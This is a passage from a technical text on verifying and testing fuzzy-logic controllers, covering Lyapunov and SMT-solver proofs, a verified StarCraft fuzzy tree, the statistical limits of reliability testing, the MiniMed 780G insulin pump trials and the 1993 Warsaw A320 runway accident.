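The top-left entry ranges from -3 to -1 and the bottom-right one from -1 to -0.75, which gives four matrices, one for each combination of extremes. Sel and colleagues use a more elaborate function here, but $V = x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ already works for all four. For the matrix closest to failing, with entries -1 and -0.75, it gives

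$$\dot V = -2(x_1 + x_2)^2 - x_2^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at equilibrium. The largest level that fits inside the range is $k = 0.5$, so the proof covers starting values of $x_1$ up to about 0.71 when $x_2$ is zero. The plant is in fact far more forgiving. With $x_2 = 0$ the first equation becomes $\dot x_1 = -x_1(x_1 + 2)$, and the plant returns from any $x_1$ above -2, even from 100.

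Engineers call the method conservative because of results like this. An unstable model never passes the test, but the method can miss much of the region of attraction, and it can fail altogether on a stable plant. Two reasons are that a single bowl-shaped function has to suit every rule and that the inequalities don't take the membership functions into account. The inequalities have to hold for every possible set of weights, changing arbitrarily fast, including combinations that the plant never produces. A rule for a cold boiler and one for a hot boiler may never be active together, but $P$ still has to satisfy the conditions for an instant switch between them.

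Recent work mostly tries to reduce this pessimism. Lee and Kim (2023), in *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems*, put the membership functions' equilibrium values into the inequalities. They prove that the resulting conditions are less conservative near equilibrium than existing ones that blend several matrices. Another difficulty arises when the controller's membership functions differ from the plant model's, for instance because the model's weights depend on something the controller can't measure. *New result on mismatched double fuzzy summation inequality* (2025) gives a less conservative condition for that case without adding unknowns for the software to find.

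Sel and colleagues enlarge the proven region in two ways. They take $V$ as the larger of $x^{\top} P_1 x$ and $x^{\top} P_2 x$, which allows shapes that a single ellipse can't have. They also rewrite the plant in new coordinates, repeat the analysis, and add the new region to the old one. This is sound because a starting state needs only one valid proof, but their worked example seems to contain a mistake. The second new coordinate, $y$, follows $\dot y = (y^2 - 1)y$. For $y$ between -0.55 and 0.55, the range they chose, the factor in brackets runs from -1 to -0.70. The eight matrices they print have -1.17 or -0.83 in that position, apparently because they used the cube of $y$ instead of its square. These matrices don't cover the actual plant, so the enlarged region remains unproven until somebody redoes the calculation. Rerunning the optimization wouldn't reveal such an error, but a reviewer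 can find it with a calculator by checking the matrices against the plant's equations.

In *Data-driven nonquadratic stabilization of Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy systems*, Coutinho, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) derive a stabilizing controller without writing down the plant's equations. They use recorded trajectories of the plant and a list of variables on which the rules may depend. This would help with plants like cement kilns, for which nobody has good equations. But somebody still has to supply the list, and the guarantee depends on the list including the variables that matter.

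### Asking a solver about the pendulum

Arnett and colleagues took a more direct route with their pendulum controller. Instead of allowing for every possible set of weights, they gave the controller's actual formulas to Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft. The design choices behind the worked example made this possible. Within a cell, each triangular membership function is a straight line, so multiplying degrees for "and" produces only simple products of the inputs. Because neighbouring triangles overlap exactly, the weighted average needs no division. The program also replaces any input outside the scaled range with the nearest limit, so the cells cover every input. The torque in each cell is therefore

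$$T = K_1 e + K_2 \dot e + K_{12}\, e \dot e + K_c,$$

where the four constants differ from cell to cell. Seven sets per input leave six gaps between centres, hence 6 × 6 = 36 cells. Z3 can reason exactly about polynomials like this one. It couldn't have done so if the designers had chosen bell-shaped membership functions, which involve exponentials.

To prove a requirement with an SMT solver, an engineer asks for a counterexample. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the requirement holds for every value in the range. If it answers "satisfiable", it also supplies the offending values. Arnett and colleagues first asked about the direction of the torque:

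$$(e > 0 \text{ and } \dot e > 0 \Rightarrow T > 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (e < 0 \text{ and } \dot e < 0 \Rightarrow T < 0).$$

When the error and the error rate have the same sign, the rod is leaning and falling further, so the torque has to oppose the fall. Z3 found no counterexample in any cell. This result applies only when the signs match, so it doesn't prove that the controller never pushes the wrong way. When the signs differ, the rod is leaning but already swinging back. It may need a push in either direction, depending on the angle and the speed, and Arnett and colleagues set no requirement for this case.

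This proof can be done without a solver. In the quarter of the rule table where neither input is negative, the middle entry is ZE and all the others are positive. A weighted average of these entries is positive unless all the weight is on ZE, which happens only when the rod is upright and still. The same argument, with the signs reversed, covers the opposite quarter. But an engineer can easily make a mistake in such an argument, and Z3 can repeat the check after every change to the rules.

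Arnett and colleagues also tested their set-up by planting a fault. They changed the output of the rule for a negative big error and a negative big error rate from a negative big torque to a positive big one, so the controller pushed a falling rod further over. Z3 identified the cell containing the violation. The faulty rule affects only one of the 36 cells, and if the sets are evenly spaced, the torque has the wrong sign only near one corner of that cell. The reversed table from the earlier checks would fail the same test immediately.

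Planting a fault to see whether the solver finds it is an exercise worth copying, because an answer of "unsatisfiable" can also mean that the engineer mistyped the question, for instance by giving the solver contradictory ranges. If the solver finds the fault, that is good evidence that the engineer asked the intended question.

### Why the stability proof failed

The next requirement was stability. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright, the pendulum's mass and length turn its equation of motion into $\ddot\theta = 3(T + 4.905 \sin\theta)$. Arnett and colleagues chose a candidate resembling the energy of a swinging pendulum, using intuition and a few simulations:

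$$V = \tfrac12 \dot\theta^2 + 243(1 - \cos\theta), \qquad \dot V = 3\dot\theta\,(T + 85.905 \sin\theta).$$

They required $\dot V \le 0$ for leans of up to 0.1255 radians (about 7 degrees) and rates of up to 1.628 radians per second. Z3 can't handle sines, so they replaced the sine with the first three terms of its Taylor series, which introduces an error of less than one ten-billionth over this range.

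Arnett and colleagues tried simulation first. They calculated $\dot V$ at many points and never got a positive value, and the pendulum settled upright from every starting state in an evenly spaced grid. But Z3 found states with a positive $\dot V$ in 8 of the 36 cells. The team ran 5,000 more simulations starting in those cells and still concluded that the controller was probably stable, but they described the proof as inconclusive and pointed to the difficulty of choosing a candidate $V$.

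A short argument that isn't in their paper explains the failure. When the rod is turning in the positive direction, $\dot V \le 0$ requires $T \le -85.905 \sin\theta$. When it is turning in the negative direction, the same condition requires $T \ge -85.905 \sin\theta$. The torque doesn't jump as the rate passes through zero, so at zero rate both have to hold:

$$T = -85.905 \sin\theta \quad \text{exactly, at every angle.}$$

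But when the error rate is zero, the controller's formula reduces to $T = K_1 e + K_c$, a straight line in each cell. A straight line can't match a sine curve exactly, and wherever the two differ, $\dot V$ is positive for some small error rate, either positive or negative. This must happen in at least one cell for each of the six ranges of the error, so any controller of this design would have failed in at least six cells, and the failure is not evidence against the controller.

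The number of failing cells says little either. In an earlier draft, Arnett and colleagues used a different candidate and Z3 found violations in only two cells. They later considered letting the solver search for better constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ in

$$V = c_1(1 - \cos\theta) + \tfrac12 c_2 \dot\theta^2,$$

but found the computation expensive and the results inconclusive. By the argument above, no choice of constants could have worked, because every function of this form still requires the torque at zero rate to be a multiple of the sine.

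The conventional controller that they built for comparison shows the same effect more plainly. It is a PD controller, a PID controller without the integral term, and its torque is $T = -113\theta - 7.6\dot\theta$. It failed the Z3 test too, with 334 in place of 243 in the candidate. At a lean of 0.1 radians, $\dot V$ is positive only for rates between 0 and 0.04 radians per second. Such states make up less than 1 per cent of the range, so it isn't surprising that the simulation missed them. Yet this controller is stable, as a better candidate proves:

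$$V = \tfrac12\dot\theta^2 + 169.5\,\theta^2 - 14.715(1 - \cos\theta), \qquad \dot V = -22.8\,\dot\theta^2.$$

This candidate works because it uses the controller's own torque at zero rate instead of a sine curve. The same method gives a candidate for the fuzzy controller. Let $T_0(\theta)$ be its torque at angle $\theta$ and zero rate, and take

$$V = \tfrac12\dot\theta^2 - 3\int_0^{\theta} \bigl(T_0(s) + 4.905 \sin s\bigr)\, ds, \qquad \dot V = 3\dot\theta\,\bigl(T(\theta, \dot\theta) - T_0(\theta)\bigr).$$

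Now $\dot V \le 0$ holds if turning faster in one direction never makes the controller push harder in that direction. The rule table guarantees this because, in every column, the conclusion stays the same or increases as the error rate goes from NB to PB. $V$ must also be positive, which it is if the controller's torque at rest exceeds the torque from gravity at every angle. Gravity contributes at most about 0.6 newton-metres in this range, while the original candidate assumed a controller torque of up to 10.8. An engineer with the tuned controller's numbers could prove stability by confirming that the output centres are in order and that the torque is large enough.

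With both candidates, $\dot V$ is zero whenever the rod is momentarily still, so the basic test shows only that the rod stays near equilibrium. LaSalle's principle shows that it also returns there. The principle allows $\dot V$ to be zero at some states away from equilibrium, provided that the plant can't stay among them. The rod meets this condition because it starts moving immediately if it is leaning and at rest.

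Programs can also search for Lyapunov functions. A common method is to propose a candidate, use a solver to look for a counterexample, and use any counterexample to improve the next candidate. *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, a 2025 comparison of several such programs, reports that a search based on Z3 stopped without success after ten rounds on at least three example systems. On one group of examples, every method failed until it used LaSalle's principle. In another case, a function from the numerical toolbox SOSTOOLS failed exact verification, even after a negligible term was removed. An engineer who finds a function by numerical optimization should therefore check it with an exact method before calling the result a proof.

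### Repairing a trained fuzzy tree

A solver can also check learned rules. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, trained a genetic fuzzy tree to play a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. The tree controlled six marines (infantry), a medivac that heals them and a siege tank against 16 fast-moving zerglings. The tank's shells also hurt friendly units near the target. The game's built-in controller normally lost with at least seven zerglings still alive. After 9,000 simulated battles, the best version of the tree killed all 16 and kept four marines alive.

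The tree consisted of six small Mamdani systems with 25 rules each. One of them calculated a bid for healing each marine, for example, and three worked together to calculate a bid for each possible tank shot. The tank fired only if its highest bid exceeded 0.5. Ernest and colleagues wrote four requirements and checked them with JKind, a program that can prove that a property holds in every state a system can reach:

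| Requirement | Trained system | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| If a marine is very healthy and not under attack, its healing bid is very low | Violated | Changed one rule's conclusion |
| If another marine is already attacking a nearly dead target, the bid to fire at it is very low | Proved | None needed |
| If a shot would hurt a friendly unit in low health, fire only if it would do very high damage to the enemy | Violated | Lowered the outputs of the system that rates a shot's safety |
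| Never fire if the shot would hurt any friendly unit | Violated | Retuned the tank's systems by hand |

Each counterexample came with specific numbers. For the first requirement, JKind found a case in which a marine in perfect health and under no attack bid 0.3 for healing, above the limit of 0.25. Only one rule is active at those values, and changing its conclusion from "low" to "very low" fixed the problem. For the third requirement, the tank bid 0.55 on a shot that would have hit a friendly unit with a quarter of its health left. After each repair, JKind proved that the requirement held for all inputs.

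Because the rules were readable, a person could trace the number the solver identified to a rule and judge what else the change would affect. The researchers also tried one large system for the tank, with 625 rules instead of 75. It scored slightly better in the game, but they kept the smaller systems because they would be easier to verify and explain. All three researchers work for Thales Avionics, which sells the fuzzy-tree software used in the study.

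The study also shows that a system can meet its requirements and still perform badly if those requirements are poorly chosen. The third requirement protects only units with between 15 and 40 per cent of their health. In a test battle, the tank fired on zerglings surrounding a marine who had less than 15 per cent, and killed him without breaking the rule. The fourth requirement had the opposite problem. The version of the tree that met it made the tank hold its fire while the zerglings killed the marines. The tank then couldn't hit enemies that had come too close, and its side lost the battle.

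The fourth proof seems to conflict with the test battle, in which the tank began with a safe shot. An ordinary fuzzy system's output changes continuously with its inputs. If the tank's bid stays below 0.5 whenever damage to friendly units is even slightly above zero, it can't rise above 0.5 when the damage is exactly zero, so the tank should never fire. Perhaps the repaired system has a jump at zero, or the property given to JKind included a margin that the published formula lacks. In a real safety review, the reviewers would have to find out which explanation is correct.

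Ernest and colleagues proved which bids the tree makes, but not that any marine survives the game. Proving survival would need a model of movement, damage and reloading times, which they left for future work. Similarly, the direction proof for the pendulum covers the torque but not how the rod then moves.

Another approach starts from the trained system. *Formal Descriptive Modeling for Self-verification of Fuzzy Network Systems* (Macmann, Graves and Cohen, 2023) describes a way to extract criteria from a fuzzy network and compare them with the designers' own, using a flight subsystem as an example. The comparison is essential because the extracted criteria describe what the system does, even if that behavior is wrong.

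### How quickly the work grows

A controller with two inputs and 36 cells is small enough for a solver to check every cell. With six inputs and seven sets per input, there would be $6^6 = 46{,}656$ cells, and the formula in each cell could contain products of all six inputs.

Trees have fewer rules but more complicated formulas. An ordinary decision tree follows a series of yes-or-no questions to one answer. *Verification of Fuzzy Decision Trees* (2023) examines a related system, in which each question splits the weight between both branches and the output combines all the answers. The weights multiply along each path, so a tree ten levels deep can produce polynomials of degree ten. The degree grows similarly in a genetic fuzzy tree when one layer multiplies products from the layer below.

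The paper proves that verifying fuzzy decision trees is NP-complete. Roughly, a program can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. Most computer scientists believe no such method is possible, so the worst-case time for a proof probably grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Verifying neural networks is hard in the same way, so using fuzzy rules instead does not avoid the problem in principle.

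In practice, the worst case may be rare. The paper's algorithm starts with rough bounds on the output and refines them only where they are too loose to give an answer. On a selection of public data sets, it was faster than an off-the-shelf SMT solver. It makes sense to try the verification tool on an early version of the controller, while the designers can still simplify it. A solver timeout proves nothing, so it shouldn't count as a pass in the safety argument.

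### What the proofs assume

Every proof about a closed loop assumes that the plant model is right. The pendulum equation leaves out friction, flexing of the rod and the limit on how fast the motor can respond. Leaving out friction is harmless, since friction at the pivot would normally help the rod settle, but other omissions aren't. A designer can sometimes allow for uncertainty by proving the property for a range of masses and lengths, though this gives the solver a harder problem.

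The proofs also assume that the controller receives the true state immediately. The PD controller is provably stable under that assumption, but a standard small-angle calculation shows that a delay of about 0.04 seconds between measurement and torque is enough to make the rod's oscillations grow. A slow sensor, a noise filter and a busy processor could together cause such a delay. A sensor wired backwards is worse, because a torque that opposes the measured fall would then push the rod in the direction it is really falling.

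A proof also holds only for the stated range and the written requirement. A proof for leans of up to 7 degrees does not cover a rod knocked to 20 degrees, and one for marines with 15 to 40 per cent of their health does not cover a marine with 10 per cent.

Finally, the code has to compute the same function as the model in the proof. A solver works with exact numbers, while an industrial controller may round its degrees of membership. The basic level of IEC 61131-7 doesn't multiply degrees for "and", so moving the pendulum's rules to a product that offers only that level would change the output slightly. The change would be too small to notice by watching the rod, but the proof would not apply to the running controller.

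## Testing the complete system, and what tests cannot show

Tests run the actual controller, with its rounding, delays and wiring, so they can expose mistakes in the assumptions behind a proof. But each test covers only one situation. Engineers usually test a controller for a dangerous plant in four stages: simulation, hardware in the loop, supervised operation and a field trial. At each stage they replace something simulated with something real, so a failure does more damage.

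### From simulation to the field

In a simulation, both the plant and the controller are programs. An engineer can run thousands of cases overnight, including cases nobody would risk on real equipment, such as a valve sticking open at full pressure. Simulation is good at finding poor tuning and rules that make the plant oscillate. It can't reveal that the plant model is missing friction or a delay, because the simulation runs on that model. It also isn't a fair test of a genetic fuzzy tree if the search tuned the tree in the same simulator. In that case, the testers need a different simulator, preferably written by other people.

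For hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers load the finished program onto the real control computer and connect it to another computer that simulates the plant in real time. The plant is still only a set of equations, but this stage can expose late readings, mismatched units and rounding errors. A delay of about 0.04 seconds was enough to make the pendulum's PD controller unstable, and slow hardware would reveal this problem where a simulation without delays would miss it. Engineers can also unplug a sensor or freeze its reading to see how the controller responds.

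Supervised operation uses the real plant, with somebody ready to take over. Engineers often begin by running the controller in shadow mode, in which it calculates commands that nobody carries out, and compare those commands with the operators' decisions. This is safe, but the loop is open, so shadow mode would not have revealed Assilian's pressure fluctuations, which arose from the controller's own commands acting on the engine. Even when the controller is controlling the plant, a good supervisor steps in early, so engineers don't learn whether the controller would have recovered unaided.

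In a field trial, ordinary users operate the system for weeks or months. Engineers first see worn parts, skipped maintenance and people silencing alarms they find annoying during this trial. A failure at this stage can injure someone, and an event that happens once in ten years will probably not happen during the trial. If the trial leads to a change in the rules, the new version has to go through at least some of the earlier stages again.

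### A bad rule that tests can miss

Arnett and colleagues planted a fault in their pendulum controller that shows how much the choice of tests matters. They reversed one of its 49 conclusions, so that a negative big error with a negative big error rate produced a positive big torque. Z3 found the affected cell without running any tests. If the fuzzy sets are evenly spaced, we can calculate exactly how likely a tester is to find it.

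Let $a$ be the degree to which the error is negative big and $b$ the degree to which the error rate is. In the corner cell where the bad rule is active, the other three rules all have the conclusion -1, so the output is

$$y = ab \times 1 + (1 - ab) \times (-1) = 2ab - 1.$$

The output should be negative everywhere in this cell, but it is positive wherever $ab > 1/2$. Since $a$ and $b$ each run evenly from 0 to 1 across the cell, the share of the cell with the wrong sign is

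$$\int_{1/2}^{1} \left(1 - \frac{1}{2a}\right) da = \frac{1 - \ln 2}{2} \approx 0.153.$$

The cell is one of 36, so the controller pushes the wrong way in about 0.43 per cent of the input space. If a tester picks inputs uniformly at random and checks only the sign of the torque, the chance of missing the fault with $n$ tests is about $0.9957^n$.

A stricter check, comparing each output with the intended number, makes the fault much easier to find. The original controller's output is exactly -1 throughout the corner cell, and the bad rule changes it everywhere inside, so a tester can find the fault in 1/36 of the input space, or 2.8 per cent. Testing each of the 49 pairs of set centres is better still, because a single rule holds to degree 1 at each pair and the output is that rule's conclusion.

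| Tests | Check | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random inputs | Sign of the torque | 65% |
| 1,000 random inputs | Sign of the torque | 1.4% |
| 100 random inputs | Exact output | 6% |
| 49 pairs of set centres | Sign or exact output | 0% |

An evenly spaced grid of tests can also miss a fault. Suppose a tester divides the input space into a 10 × 10 grid of squares and tests the middle of each. At the test point closest to the corner, the error and the error rate are both -0.9, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0.7 and the output is $2 \times 0.49 - 1 = -0.02$. The output has the correct sign there, and all 100 tests pass.

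Random inputs reach the bad region more often than normal operation does, because a well-controlled rod stays near upright. The rod enters that region only if it leans by about 6 degrees or more while still falling at about 78 degrees a second or more. If the scaled error and error rate are independent and normally distributed around zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that a given reading falls in the region is less than one in four billion. The controller could run for months without a problem and then fail after a hard knock, when it is most needed, so testers have to start the rod in that state deliberately.

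Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, explain why it is hard to generalize from successful software tests. A steel beam that holds 10 tonnes will almost certainly hold 9, but a program can behave correctly for one input and wildly for the next. Their study group was advising the British nuclear industry on software in general, but the formulas of a fuzzy controller are better behaved. With the pendulum's evenly spaced triangles and outputs between -1 and 1, a change in one input changes the output by at most six times as much. If a test gives an output of -0.6, the output must therefore stay negative until the changes in the two inputs add up to at least 0.1.

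With a fine enough grid, this limit lets testers draw conclusions about the inputs between their tests. It would also have shown how narrow the pass at -0.02 was, since that result guarantees the right sign only for changes of less than about 0.003. But the limit applies to the fuzzy formulas, and the program around them may contain yes-or-no code that breaks it, such as a line that sets the torque to zero when a counter overflows.

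### How much a clean record proves

A fuzzy controller with fixed rules always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so the randomness in its failures comes from the plant and its surroundings. The planted rule fails whenever something knocks the rod into the bad region, which might happen once a century on a quiet bench and once an hour on a ship. A measured failure rate is therefore valid only for use in similar conditions.

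Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system runs continuously for a year (8,766 hours) without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about one failure every 2,900 hours. Such a record therefore does not rule out a system that fails every four months on average.

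Airliner designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take about 340 years. If one failure occurs in $n$ hours of testing, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Fixing the fault doesn't bring the bound back to $3/n$, because the corrected program is a new one that hasn't been tested for those hours.

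Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two possible ways around the problem. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and extrapolate the trend, but Butler and Finelli found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they should almost never fail together. But that independence needs evidence, and in earlier experiments, separately written programs had tended to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues later agreed, writing that claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence "are not believable".

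Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the problem another way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor has no prior opinion and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After $n$ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $m$ hours is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(n+m)}\, d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\, d\lambda} = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

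A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000.

Assessors do have prior opinions, which may draw on proofs, design reviews and the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps but did not think it could close such a large gap. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proposed that the assessor state a probability $q$ that the program has no dangerous fault, then make the most pessimistic assumption about the failure rate if there is such a fault.

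Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Let $u$ be the probability that a faulty program would have survived those 1,000 hours. The probability of surviving another 10,000 is then at least

$$\min_{0 \le u \le 1} \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,u^{11}}{0.9 + 0.1\,u} \approx 0.93.$$

That is far better than 9 per cent, but 90 of the 93 percentage points come from the assessor's opinion rather than the test. If the assessor gives the program only an even chance of being free of dangerous faults, the result falls to about 60 per cent. The calculation is sound, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can justify a high value of $q$. Littlewood and colleagues warn that assessors should expect design mistakes even in fairly small and simple programs. An SMT proof is strong evidence that a small fuzzy controller meets its written requirements, but it is not evidence that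 those requirements are complete.

The same study group advises against building a safety case that needs more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate, and it calls the demonstrable levels "quite modest". Engineers can test for modest targets. For example, if an independent trip system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, they can show that it meets this target by running about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure.

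### The MiniMed 780G insulin pump

Automated insulin delivery is a rare case of fuzzy logic in a high-stakes product with published human trials. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and occasionally death. Too little can cause ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G receives a glucose reading from a sensor under the skin every five minutes and adjusts the insulin, though users still have to enter their meals.

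#### Which part is fuzzy

The fuzzy part of the pump goes back to MD-Logic, a controller that researchers at Schneider Children's Medical Centre in Israel began developing in 2007. MD-Logic uses fuzzy logic to imitate the reasoning of diabetes caregivers, according to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants. The project led to a company, DreaMed Diabetes, and Med-Tech News' *Artificial pancreas algorithm used in new Medtronic system* reports that the company's agreement with Medtronic brought the algorithm into the 780G. The manufacturer's page, MiniMed's *What are automated insulin delivery systems?*, confirms that the pump's algorithm "includes technology developed by DreaMed Diabetes".

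The 780G, however, is only partly a fuzzy controller. The Jaeb Center for Health Research's trial protocol *Home Use of MD-Logic Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2020) describes the comparison between Medtronic's earlier algorithm and the new one as "PID vs. PID + Fuzzy Logic". The review *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* lists the 780G as a PID controller that takes account of insulin already given and adds automatic correction doses. The 780G probably uses fuzzy logic for those correction doses, although this is an inference from the two descriptions.

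Some of the limits on the corrections are public. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* explains that the pump considers a correction every five minutes if glucose is above 120 mg/dL and the background insulin rate has reached its maximum. The pump also predicts whether the extra dose would bring glucose below 79 mg/dL within two hours. These thresholds and the forecast do not reveal the membership functions. MiniMed's *Scientific Publications* includes an explanation of the algorithm that the company's engineers published in March 2024. But *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* notes that details of the commercial algorithms remain proprietary. To repeat the rule checks and proofs, an outside reviewer would need the full rule base and its settings from the manufacturer.

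#### From hospital to home

MD-Logic's first published human test, in 2010, involved seven adults in closed-loop sessions of 8 and 24 hours. According to a trial record on Veeva, the researchers next planned to have 54 young people at diabetes camps spend one night on the fuzzy controller and one on an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Between 9 and 20 patients would then try the controller at home for up to four nights. Nights were a sensible place to start because people don't eat or exercise in their sleep. In *Nocturnal Glucose Control with an Artificial Pancreas at a Diabetes Camp* (2013), Moshe Phillip and colleagues reported 7 episodes of glucose below 63 mg/dL on the fuzzy controller and 22 on the ordinary pump.

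Medtronic's earlier PID system went through a similar stage. *Automated hybrid closed-loop control with a proportional-integral-derivative based system* describes supervised hotel stays of four to five days, first with 9 adults and then with 15 adolescents. The combined algorithm also went through a hotel stage, with 12 adolescents and young adults, before longer trials at home.

#### The pivotal trial

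Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System* (2023) reproduces the evidence summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepared when it approved the pump. In the pivotal trial, 289 people aged 7 to 75 started a 90-day period of home use, and 275 completed it. They wore an older pump running the same algorithm. For the preceding two weeks they had used this pump with the automatic corrections switched off, which provided the comparison:

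| Share of time with glucose | Ages 7–17, before | Ages 7–17, during | Ages 18–75, before | Ages 18–75, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | 59.4% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 75.0% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 38.0% | 27.0% | 26.2% | 22.6% |

The improvement among children is large, but the trial had no control group and tested no hypothesis. Some of the change may have come from practice with the pump and regular contact with the research staff.

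The harms are more informative about the complete system. There was no ketoacidosis. One child had severe hypoglycaemia with a seizure, but this happened before the 90-day period, with the pump in manual mode. The investigators recorded 43 episodes of severe hyperglycaemia (very high glucose) and attributed 25 of them to the device. All 25 apparently occurred because the infusion set (the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) had become blocked, bent or pulled out. No check of the rule base could have found this problem, because the controller commanded insulin that never reached the patient.

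There were no cases of ketoacidosis in the 90-day period, but that period adds up to only about 70 years of use, so the $3/n$ upper bound on the rate is about 4 cases per 100 users a year. Showing a rate below 1 per 1,000 users a year would have required roughly 12,000 people for 90 days with no cases. The bound also applies only to people like the participants. The trial excluded anyone who had recently had ketoacidosis or needed medical help for severe hypoglycaemia, as well as people who couldn't feel their glucose falling. It also required a companion in the building at night. These precautions are reasonable in a trial, but people who live alone or have such a history will want to use the pump too.

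#### The randomized trial

A randomized trial called FLAIR (Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation) made a fairer comparison. According to MedPath's *Home Use of MD-Logic Automated Insulin Delivery System*, people aged 14 to 29 used the PID system for 12 weeks and the combined system for another 12, in random order, and they knew which one they were using. Staff told them not to rely on automatic mode during significant illness or while taking acetaminophen (paracetamol), which can distort glucose readings, so the trial provides little evidence about those conditions.

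*A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults*, an NHS summary of results for 113 people, reports that the combined system reduced the time spent above 180 mg/dL by 3 percentage points without increasing hypoglycaemia. *New closed-loop insulin systems* adds that it produced fewer alerts, which matters because people who tire of alerts may switch the automation off.

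FLAIR is good evidence that the new system is better than the old one, but it can't show that fuzzy logic is the reason. The new system also gave automatic correction doses, which the old one did not, and participants could lower its glucose target from 120 to 100 mg/dL. A conventional algorithm with the same features might have done just as well. A trial could isolate the effect of the fuzzy rules by comparing two systems that differ only in how they calculate the dose.

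#### After approval

Fast-acting insulins change the plant even if the pump stays the same, because the body responds sooner to each dose. Medtronic tested the 780G with two of them, Fiasp and Lyumjev, in separate trials of 223 and 244 people, without control groups, before the FDA approved these uses in December 2025. Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System* (2025) reports no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis caused by the device in either trial, though Lyumjev irritated the skin more often.

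Medtronic also drew on more than 9 million patient-days (about 216 million hours) of use of the 670G, the 780G's predecessor. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14 per billion hours, and it would apply to the older algorithm.

Use by the public can also reveal faults unrelated to control. In 2024, Medtronic warned users of its 600 and 700 series pumps, which include the 780G, that a drop or knock could damage the electronics and drain the battery early. The FDA put the notice in its most serious category because a pump without power stops delivering insulin.

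### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's braking logic worked as its designers had specified, and although it was not fuzzy, it was as easy to read as any fuzzy rule.

An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reverse thrust and full spoilers can be catastrophic in the air. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's designers therefore made the computer check that the aircraft was on the ground. In simplified form, the logic was:

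- Raise the spoilers if both main landing-gear legs carry weight, or if the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Allow reverse thrust if both main landing-gear legs carry weight.

The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and slightly banked, but the wind had shifted and was now behind them. The right wheels touched down first, and the left leg did not carry weight until about nine seconds later. The wheels slid over the water without spinning up properly. Neither condition was met, so the spoilers stayed down and reverse thrust remained locked while the aircraft used hundreds of metres of runway. The Polish investigators put much of the blame on the crew's decisions, including the excessive speed, but the logic prevented braking when the crew needed it most.

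Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* uses the Warsaw accident as an example of the limits of intelligent systems. Verification would have found nothing wrong, because the program matched its specification. Harper also points out that formal methods tend to cover "how to define a system, not what system to define".

Fuzzy sets would probably not have helped. Suppose the rule is "if the left leg is loaded and the right leg is loaded, raise the spoilers", where "loaded" is a matter of degree. If the right leg is loaded to degree 1 and the left to degree 0, the condition holds to degree 0 whether "and" means the minimum or the product of the two degrees. The designer would have needed another rule for landing on one leg, and somebody would have had to think of that situation to write it.

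Testers have the same difficulty. A banked touchdown, a tailwind and a flooded runway are each fairly ordinary, but a tester working from the specification has no particular reason to combine them. It is more productive to take each condition in the rules and ask when the sensor reading could differ from the fact it stands for. Weight on both legs stood for "the aircraft is on the ground", but in Warsaw the aircraft was on the ground with weight on only one leg. The same question about the insulin pump would lead a reviewer to the case of the bent needle, in which the pump records a dose that the patient never received.

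## What can no longer be checked when the controller is learned

After the Warsaw accident, investigators could read the braking logic and see which conditions had kept the spoilers down. A reviewer learns less from reading the rules when a program has chosen the numbers in them, and a neural network that replaces the rules leaves none to read. Tests still work on both kinds of learned controller, with the same limits as before. Proofs often work too, although it is harder to decide what to prove.

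### Rules tuned on data

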